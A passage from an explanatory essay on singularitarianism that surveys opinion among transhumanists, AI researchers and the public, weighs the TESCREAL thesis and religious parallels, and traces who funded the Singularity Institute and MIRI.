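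The weights also affect the results. Admitting a risk counts 1 point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical solution counts 2 points for it. An executive who writes one sentence saying that AI could be dangerous and another describing research to make it safe is therefore classed as a supporter. Some readers will agree, since the executive is still relying on technology. Others will object that a fault in a machine is the kind of problem engineers should solve.

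Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores do not measure anyone's beliefs. They are even less useful for identifying believers in superintelligence, because none of the labels covers it. Andreessen scores very high without predicting superintelligence, and Amodei scored very low in 2023 while his company was building some of the world's most powerful AI. The study is more useful for tracking how public arguments change. In 2020 Pichai, the head of Google, wrote that good regulation would consider safety, fairness and accountability. In 2025 he wrote that regulation should address risks "without stymying innovation".

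### Transhumanists in surveys

The World Transhumanist Association had about 5,000 members when it surveyed them in 2007. More than nine in ten respondents expected human progress to come from human effort rather than divine help. Two-thirds called themselves atheist, agnostic, secular humanist or something similar, and a third were religious or spiritual, including 8% who were Christian and 4% who were Buddhist. Left-wing respondents outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by a wide margin, and 16% of respondents chose the label "technoprogressive", meaning a left-wing transhumanist.

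In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008) reports that almost a third of members expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, a critic, took this to mean that many members were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm. But "cataclysmic" can also mean sudden and overwhelming, so someone who looked forward to the singularity might well have agreed with the statement.

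*Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports a later survey that mentioned singularitarianism by name. The respondents were readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-leaning transhumanist think tank that Hughes co-founded. Almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, and about a quarter supported only transhumanism. Only 52% of those who supported singularitarianism expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else, and Hughes admitted that it was unclear what the supporters had in mind. Support for singularitarianism was higher among the radical left (58%) than among other readers (45%), which does not fit his view that it appeals especially to libertarians. But libertarians who read a left-leaning site may not have been typical.

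### AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave this a 50% chance by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the date was 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

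When the researchers asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the median date was 69 years later. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Small changes in wording evidently affect the answers a great deal, so anyone who quotes a single date from the survey should also quote the question.

Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster, and 27% the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results does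 not reliably measure change.

Researchers who think AGI is inevitable are more likely to favour fast development, according to a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025). This fits Fisher and Severini's argument that belief in inevitability encourages people to race. But people who already like AI may also find it easier to believe that AGI is coming.

Surveys differ on how worried researchers are, largely because their questions differ. In the 2023 survey, at least 38% gave a 10% or greater chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries were asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that they mostly weren't concerned about an existential threat. Both results could be true, because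 someone may think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Company researchers may be better informed because they can see unreleased models, but people who expect an intelligence explosion may also be more likely to join an AI company.

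*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a safety meeting held that October, attributes the caution of university researchers to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. It adds that researchers now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI won't manage soon. Some say that AI will soon surpass people at every intellectual task, but they otherwise live as they did before. They expect something like superintelligence, but their behaviour doesn't show whether they want it.

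### Company staff and safety groups

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI down if the risks got ahead of human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Signing was voluntary, so the number of signatures does not measure what share of staff agree with the letter. Signing also does not show whether someone wants superintelligence, because people who hope for a good one have every reason to want a way to slow development.

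The same problem is worse in surveys of people who work on AI safety, a field that draws heavily on effective altruists and rationalists. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field allowed their answers to one such survey to be published. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who think AGI is a century away rarely become leaders in AI safety, so these answers are weak evidence of what experts in general, ordinary effective altruists or LessWrong readers believe.

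### The public

Most American voters do not want companies to build superintelligence. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

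In an earlier survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, a majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but pollsters with no such aim have found similar worries.

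Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

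These polls are good evidence that the public is uneasy, but weaker evidence about whether people would want superintelligence if they thought it was safe, because most of the questions concern the current pace or companies. They also cover only the United States.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows how many singularitarians the AI industry employs, because no published survey has asked a random sample of staff at a leading AI company whether they expect superintelligence, whether they want it, and whether that is why they work there.

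To count believers in superintelligence, a survey has to ask the same people both whether they expect it and whether they want it, and preferably let them answer anonymously. Separate surveys would not show how much the two groups overlap. If 70% of a company's staff expected superintelligence and 60% wanted it, the share who were believers could be anywhere from 30%, if the groups overlapped as little as possible, to 60%, if everyone who wanted it also expected it.

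### Who they are, and where

Most people in these groups are men, as most Extropians were. In the 2007 transhumanist survey, 90% of respondents were male. All 19 executives and investors on Pérez-Urbina's list are men, though not all of them believe in superintelligence.

The leaders are much richer than the movement's founders were. At least six of the nine men in the table above are billionaires. The nine differ in schooling. Amodei, Hassabis and Sutskever have doctorates, Altman and Zuckerberg dropped out of university, and Yudkowsky never went to high school.

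Transhumanists were more international than the companies. In *H+ and Religion*, Hughes (2007) drew on more than 1,100 replies to surveys from 2004 and 2005 and put the American share of the association's membership at 45%. In Russia, the businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045. This transhumanist aim does not require superintelligence.

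Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is a closer counterpart to the American leaders because he expects superintelligence, wants it and funds it. In June 2024 he told shareholders, whose money he was investing, that AI ten thousand times as intelligent as people would arrive within ten years, and that he was born to make it happen.

Chinese executives make similar forecasts. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was certain and was only a starting point toward the ultimate goal, a superintelligence that could improve itself. He announced more spending on AI in the same speech, and Alibaba's shares rose sharply that day. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his goal was AGI, which he thought might take two, five or ten years. His ambition was more modest than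 Wu's, but his statement is better evidence of what he believed, because his own hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek at the time and he said he had no plans to raise money.

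## Is this one ideology, and is it a religion?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that singularitarians share a single ideology with six related movements, and that this ideology grew out of eugenics. Many other critics argue that singularitarianism is a religion.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and set out their full case in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Ben Goertzel's hope that people will merge with machines, spread to the stars and re-engineer the universe. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

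Torres is a former insider. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls being mortified by Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, then coming to believe that nothing could stop the technology, and ten years later working as a research assistant on the sequel. Torres has since rejected that belief, and in November 2026 was founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and looking for donors. Gebru used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team and now runs DAIR, a research institute that studies the harm AI does.

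"The TESCREAL Bundle" makes four claims about the seven movements: they share founders and institutions, they descend from eugenics, they all aim for a utopia built by AGI, and pursuing it harms people now. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### The same people

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the First Monday paper, lists leading figures for each of the seven movements. Bostrom appears under four and Yudkowsky under three. Goertzel appears only under cosmism, but he was also the Singularity Institute's director of research. The movements' own archives confirm most of these connections, so this is the best supported of the four claims.

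The founders' overlapping memberships are weaker evidence about everyone else, because founders are the most likely to belong to several groups. In Hughes's 2013 survey, roughly a third of the transhumanists did not support singularitarianism, although the two movements are closely related. Effective altruism is less closely related. It began with a focus on global poverty, and someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets may never have heard of the Extropians. Cosmism may hardly exist as a movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

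Evidence from networks is also easy to overstate. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy as money for Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Torres can also be quick to treat contact with a movement as membership in it. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Dario Amodei had been involved in effective altruism and rationalism, and that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had shaped his outlook. Torres discussed the story under a heading that called Amodei a "TESCREAList".

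### Eugenics

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics tradition. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging people they considered fit to have children and preventing others from doing so. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979.

Some of the evidence concerns origins. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Other evidence concerns attitudes. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and other members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages of that period and apologised for it in 2023. More recently Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have subtracted points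 from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

The claim of descent from eugenics holds for transhumanism, but it is much weaker for the other movements. Good and Vinge arrived at the singularity by thinking about machines that design machines, which requires no opinion about heredity. Descent from eugenics would also be weak evidence against a movement's current ideas. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented statistical regression, which critics of eugenics use too.

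Transhumanists add that they want people to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas California's eugenics programme gave its victims no choice. Gebru and Torres regard enhancement by choice as a second wave of eugenics. They have a point, since many free choices can together put strong pressure on people, especially disabled people. But the first wave was a crime because it forced people, and a programme of voluntary enhancement does not.

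The claim that singularitarians share attitudes with eugenicists is harder to dismiss. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity and thought that people with more of it were worth more. Some arguments for letting machines succeed humanity use the same reasoning. Other singularitarian proposals do not. Under Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, for example, the programmers would have no more say than anyone else, however intelligent they were.

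### One goal or opposite goals?

Gebru and Torres cite promises of paradise as evidence that the movements share a goal. David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, wrote of "paradise engineering" throughout the universe, and Kurzweil promised an end to illness. They also cite predictions of doom, which they regard as closely related. People who make either prediction assume that a machine of almost unlimited power is coming, and either can serve as a reason to build it, because it could bring utopia or because only the right people can be trusted with such dangerous work. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom called doom the default outcome of a misaligned AGI but still thought that people should build an aligned one.

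Not everyone in the technology industry accepts the assumption. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, refuses to believe in either heaven or hell, according to Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026).

The best-known reply to the thesis is by Ozy Brennan. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, points out that the acronym covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay have blood on their hands. Brennan does find several assumptions that both men share:

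- human minds are not special or unique
- the future will become very strange very quickly
- AI is among the technologies that matter most to it
- intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars

Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, though a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both want voters to choose their leaders and the same laws to apply to everyone. Outsiders can likewise learn from hearing what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. But Brennan argues that Torres mistakes the assumptions behind a debate for a creed that everyone in the debate accepts in full. For example, many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

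Andreessen is an awkward example for both sides. His Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*), though he may well have been teasing his critics. He has compared AI to a toaster, which suggests that he thinks there is something special about minds.

Torres considers the quarrel between accelerationists and people who fear extinction a family dispute, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Torres makes the argument at more length in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, which distinguishes two kinds of eschatology, or belief about how the world will end. The descriptive kind holds that digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones, and the normative kind holds that they should. Torres places Yudkowsky among those who hold the normative belief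 because Yudkowsky said on a podcast that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get godlike beings who care about each other and have fun. He added that nobody faces that choice now. In an October 2025 article for Truthdig, Torres accused him and Nate Soares of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern about safety.

The remark is good evidence of what Yudkowsky would ultimately accept, which most people would reject, but poor evidence of what he is trying to do. He and Andreessen share hopes for the future but disagree about the danger of getting there, so they would give a legislator opposite advice on whether to ban the development of superintelligence. Their shared hopes would start to matter only if researchers learned how to build a superintelligence safely.

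Others have been harsher than Brennan. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with contradictory tenets. The philosopher Seth Lazar called it highly polemical and said it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI.

The science writer Adam Becker avoids some of these problems in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* by describing a promise instead of listing movements. His "ideology of technological salvation" holds that technology can solve every problem and remove every limit, including death. The political scientist Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review first published in 2025, praises the book as a guide to how AI works as a myth. Farrell quotes Becker's admission that the ideology is "sprawling and ill defined", and describes it as a loose community as much as a way of thinking.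 Becker's description suits the evidence better than a bundle of seven movements, since it easily fits Andreessen but excludes the donor who buys malaria nets. However, it is less precise, because someone can trust technology to solve everything without expecting superintelligence.

### Harm to people now

Gebru and Torres also argue that the race to AGI hurts people today. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. Developers trained image generators on a collection of five billion images that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. A start-up that translates Ethiopian languages lost investors who assumed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the two companies' models handled those languages badly.

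These harms are well documented, but little evidence links them to ideology. The contractor that employed the Kenyan workers also moderated posts for Facebook, which wanted cheap labour for reasons unrelated to the singularity. A company that cared only about profit would have had the same reasons to pay little, collect images carelessly and exaggerate what its models could do. Showing that ideology made things worse would require comparing companies that pursue AGI with similar ones that don't.

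Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from such harms. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave them an example when he said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but weaker for foundations and legislators, who have limited money and time to divide.

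Longtermism could in principle justify neglecting the living. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Any present need looks trivial by comparison. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers mostly regard such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who work on AI risk think the danger is likely and close. Somebody who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone alive expects 800 million deaths on average, without counting future people, so their disagreement with Torres is mainly about whether the 10% estimate is right.

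Brennan also attacks Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation. For most of history only half of children lived to fifteen, and 96% do now. That is a strong argument against halting technology, but it has no bearing on the TESCREAL thesis, since Torres could be right about the ideology even if the proposed remedy is wrong.

The paper's most useful objection, which does not depend on its claims about ideology, is that nobody can list everything a system meant to do any task might be asked to do, so nobody can test it the way an engineer tests a bridge against the loads it has to carry. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. Evaluators can still check a general model for particular dangers, such as helping hackers, but passing those tests does not show that it is safe in general.

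Gebru still holds this view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent to escape existing laws. Faults in today's products deserve more attention than they get. But METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes it harder to treat forecasts of very powerful AI as marketing alone.

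### Parallels with religion

A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". In the Rapture, as many evangelical Christians understand it, Christ lifts believers up to heaven before the world's last troubles. In 2008, John Horgan argued seriously in IEEE Spectrum that the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and that it distracted engineers from real problems such as poverty and climate change.

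That year Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected a new one, where they would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly feel trapped, but in bodies that forget and die, and they expect to live as software. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a period of upheaval has to come before the paradise in stories about AI, as it does in many religious stories.

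Hughes, also writing in 2008, placed singularitarians in a long tradition of millennialists, people who expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. He warned that such beliefs can make people passive, if they think the transformation will come anyway, or messianic, if they think a small group must save everyone.

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn lost her faith after studying at a Bible college, then read Kurzweil and found the promises she had given up, including resurrection and eternal life. She later traced the ideas back through Christian thinkers such as the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a friend of Julian Huxley. Torres similarly describes the whole movement as beginning with atheists who missed the meaning and hope of religion. The 2007 transhumanist survey gives this account some support, because most respondents were secular, but the religious minority presumably did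 not lack that meaning and hope.

Some parallels with religion are closer than others. The closest is victory over death. Altman was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 with a company that hoped to preserve brains for later digitisation. Vinge's singularity, beyond which nobody can see, resembles an end time much more than Altman's, in which people still swim in lakes. The elect, the chosen few whom God will save, is the weakest parallel if it refers to those who benefit, because Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism excludes anyone who wants a private paradise. It fits those who do the saving better, since the young Yudkowsky believed that a few programmers could decide the fate of the world and planned to be one of them.

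Greg Epstein, a humanist clergyman, finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology world. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he recalls his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, joking that he had never said there wouldn't be a God in the future. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about it and not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. Few readers took the threat seriously, but its resemblance to hell made it the best-known post in the site's history.

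Singularitarians usually respond with a list of differences, most of which Yudkowsky had already written into his principles in 2000:

- The singularity would have physical causes, with no miracles.
- It may never happen, or may kill everyone, so people have to work for a good outcome.
- It would affect believers and unbelievers alike.
- No scripture or priest has authority over what singularitarians think.
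- Evidence can change their minds.

The first difference is well supported. The second is true of Yudkowsky but less so of Kurzweil, who writes of destiny. Yudkowsky is evidence for the last, since he publicly gave up the belief that had led him to found an institute.

Some people in the industry see the resemblance to religion. Christianity Today quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that much enthusiasm for AGI seems to be "misplaced religious impulses" in people who grew up in a secular culture. The National Catholic Reporter notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called AI "godlike" and that Altman has called it a "magic intelligence in the sky". Such phrases are weak evidence of religion, because people also use religious language about secular figures such as footballers.

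### The charge in 2026

Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, argues more carefully in TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) that everyone has an eschatology, including people with no religion. The socialist politician Zohran Mamdani, for example, believes in a future that people build with free childcare and buses. Stephen Miller, an architect of the American crackdown on immigration, believes in a future that people lost and can recover. People's expectations shape what they think they ought to do now. Having an eschatology in this sense doesn't make anyone religious or irrational, but it gives the public good reason to ask AI executives what future they expect.

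Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, prefers the word "cult". She describes powerful people who expect all-knowing machines, hope to upload their minds and want to replace democracy with rule by the rich. She objects that politicians treat these ideas as too bizarre to discuss. Her objection is fair, since such beliefs now appear even in SpaceX's pitch to investors. But "cult" is a poor description, because the word normally suggests a closed group under one leader, and the heads of the AI companies are rivals who attack one another in public. The word also groups together beliefs that people can hold separately, since someone can expect superintelligence without being hostile to democracy.

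In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, the writer Sam Kahn (2026) applies the religious reading to Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, and concludes that it is a vision of paradise and not economics at all. Kahn also quotes Peter Thiel's description of Musk as "a grandmaster of sales", which suggests a simpler explanation, that the prediction is a sales pitch. Whatever Musk's motive, anyone will be able to check the prediction in 2036.

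### A church and a Mormon association

Very few people have literally worshipped AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its stated purpose in US tax filings was the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 he told Wired that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would in effect be a god, though not in the sense of making lightning. He expected machines to take charge of the planet, and he wanted them to see people as their beloved elders.

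Levandowski's organization hardly functioned as a church. It held no regular services, and at the end of 2020 he closed it and gave its $175,172 to a civil rights fund. He announced a revival in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people were involved. Unlike the followers of most religions, its members would have to build their god before they could worship it. If singularitarians were looking for something to worship, more of them would probably have joined.

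The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which began in Utah in 2006, deliberately combines transhumanist ideas with an existing faith. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that people can eventually become like God, so becoming posthuman is less of a departure for Mormons than for most Christians. The association's members affirm that God ordained science and technology as some of the means to immortality, resurrection and the creation of new worlds. They can accept that transhumanism resembles religion, and they see AI as a tool that God's children may use, not as something to worship.

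### Resemblance and truth

A belief can resemble a religion and still be true. Farrell compares AGI to the philosopher's stone, which Emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money pursuing. But in 1980 physicists in California turned a few thousand atoms of bismuth into gold. The alchemists were right that one metal can become another, though they were wrong about the method and the cost. They also wanted an elixir of eternal life, which nobody has found. Both were ancient dreams, but that was no evidence of which one was physically possible.

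The resemblance to religion can explain why people believe. Someone who longs to escape death may accept Kurzweil's forecast whether or not the evidence is good, so the number and fervour of believers are weak evidence that it is correct. Critics still have to answer the believers' arguments. METR's staff, for example, can measure whether AI speeds up AI research without knowing anyone's motives. Other parts of the creed can't be tested by measurement, such as the belief that an uploaded copy of a person would be that person, and wishful thinking can influence these more easily.

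Religious habits of thought can also distort how people act on a true belief. In journalist Sigal Samuel's rough summary, Silicon Valley's outlook is that life as we know it may soon be over, something can save us, and the stakes are so high that we should bet everything on it. The last step does not follow, because high stakes are just as good a reason to slow down, as Yudkowsky eventually concluded.

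One way to tell a forecast from a prophecy is to see how believers react when the predicted date passes. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger studied a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world on a particular day. When no flood came, several members became more convinced and started looking for converts. Yudkowsky's 2010 target for the singularity also passed without one, but he had already abandoned the plan. The same test will apply to Kurzweil in 2029, his date for human-level AI.

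## Who paid for the movement's organisations?

The early singularitarians had little money, and most of it came from a few people. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, funded it at first, and Peter Thiel soon became its most important donor. From about 2017, effective altruists and investors who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave far more than Thiel had. By then the institute, renamed MIRI, was studying how to make AI safe, and it later campaigned against superintelligence, so its donors paid for very little work on building it.

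### Living on small gifts

The institute began accepting donations from the public in April 2001. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, gives yearly totals only from 2010, so the size of Atkins's contribution is unclear.

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, began funding the institute in 2005, according to the book *The Optimist*, which Gizmodo quotes. He started by promising to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. The drive ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and he joined the institute's board of advisers just before it ended. In 2007 the institute ran a larger drive with $400,000 of matching money, half of it from Thiel, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*.

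These were large sums for the institute. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed its staff in February 2011 and recorded that it spent about $500,000 a year (Karnofsky 2011). Some research fellows worked for room, board and $1,500 a month, and Yudkowsky, the best-paid employee, earned about $80,000 a year. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that came in over the previous year, or 36% to 50%. The tax filing for 2010 shows revenue of $914,898, so his share may have been nearer 27%. The institute also could not easily absorb losses such as the contractor's theft, which had cost it the equivalent of nearly a fifth of its receipts for 2009.

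### What Thiel thought he was funding

Thiel gave his reasons in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with Reason magazine held between sessions of the 2007 Singularity Summit. He wanted to donate to worthwhile causes that markets would not support, with horizons of twenty to forty years. He said such work was too slow for companies to profit from and often too unconventional for governments and universities. He called the institute "a great example" and also mentioned research on extending life.

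Thiel did not claim to know that a singularity was coming ("I'm not saying it's going to happen"), and thought hopes for AI might have to wait centuries if Moore's law stopped. He was much surer that technology should advance quickly. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed giving up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel answered that if virtuous people did so, evil people would develop them instead, and that the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". He came close to being an investor who pays for work on superintelligence while doubting that it will come, though he talked more about technological progress in general.

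By 2023 Thiel was disappointed. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of a speech he gave to the Oxford Union debating society. He remembered the institute as a group that wanted faster progress with a little care. When he met many of its people again around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and he felt the group had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". He thought Yudkowsky confirmed this suspicion in an April 2022 essay by writing that survival was unattainable.

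The speech shows why Thiel lost sympathy with the institute, but it is weaker evidence of why he stopped funding it, because in that passage he did not mention his donations or their end. His rule about philanthropy may also have played a part, since by 2015 large companies were spending heavily on AI and the institute had found other donors.

His memory of the institute is also only partly right. Yudkowsky had decided that safety had to come first several years before Thiel gave anything. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that Thiel backed a drive that year to fund research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". The appeal, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reprinted, described powerful AI as both an opportunity and a risk. So the people Thiel funded were worried about safety all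 along, but they later stopped wanting anyone to build superintelligence soon.

Thiel has since become openly hostile. In a 2024 podcast, he said he disliked the effective altruists and the "luddites" but thought they were winning the arguments (transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, 2024). In a 2025 lecture, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*. By July 2026, he had conceded that such people were not knowingly serving anything sinister (Fortune, 2026).

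### Effective altruists and cryptocurrency

The institute began to attract a different kind of donor in the winter of 2010–11, when Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000. The appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", much the same idea as effective altruism.

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal of its ideas, and had found nobody. A few days of conversation is a weak test, but the story suggests that the institute's argument persuaded him more than its achievements did. At least four of the major donors of 2013 had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

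In 2011 Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. Some people had told him that a gift was justified anyway, because with so much at stake even a minute chance of success was enough. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", a name for arguments in which a large enough promised reward makes any tiny chance look worth paying for. The institute's staff said they rejected the argument too.

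He later helped found Open Philanthropy, which mostly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, though its own review had compared the research it examined to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. In 2017 it promised another $3.75 million over three years, after researchers had praised MIRI's paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million, of which $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, according to the AI-written reference site Longterm Wiki. The grants show that Open Philanthropy thought the problem MIRI worked on was important enough to fund people whose methods it doubted, but they are poor evidence that it shared the institute's beliefs, because it had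 publicly disagreed with MIRI.

MIRI's money from cryptocurrency came in a few large gifts. In 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of Ripple, gave coins worth $500,000, or 44% of MIRI's revenue that year. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $763,970 in 2017. In 2021 an anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Buterin gave another $4,378,159 in Ethereum's currency that year, and the two gifts made up 78% of MIRI's 2021 revenue.

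| Years | MIRI's yearly revenue | Main known source | What it was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | No extracted figures | Brian Atkins, at first | Designing a Friendly AI |
| 2005–2012 | $0.6–1.6 million from 2009 | Thiel | Preparing to build one, and running the Summits |
| 2013–2016 | $1.1–2.4 million | Mixed, including McCaleb | Mathematics of safe AI |
| 2017–2020 | $4.8–7.8 million | Open Philanthropy | Safety research, mostly unpublished from 2018 |
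| 2021 | $25.6 million | Ethereum investors | Safety research |
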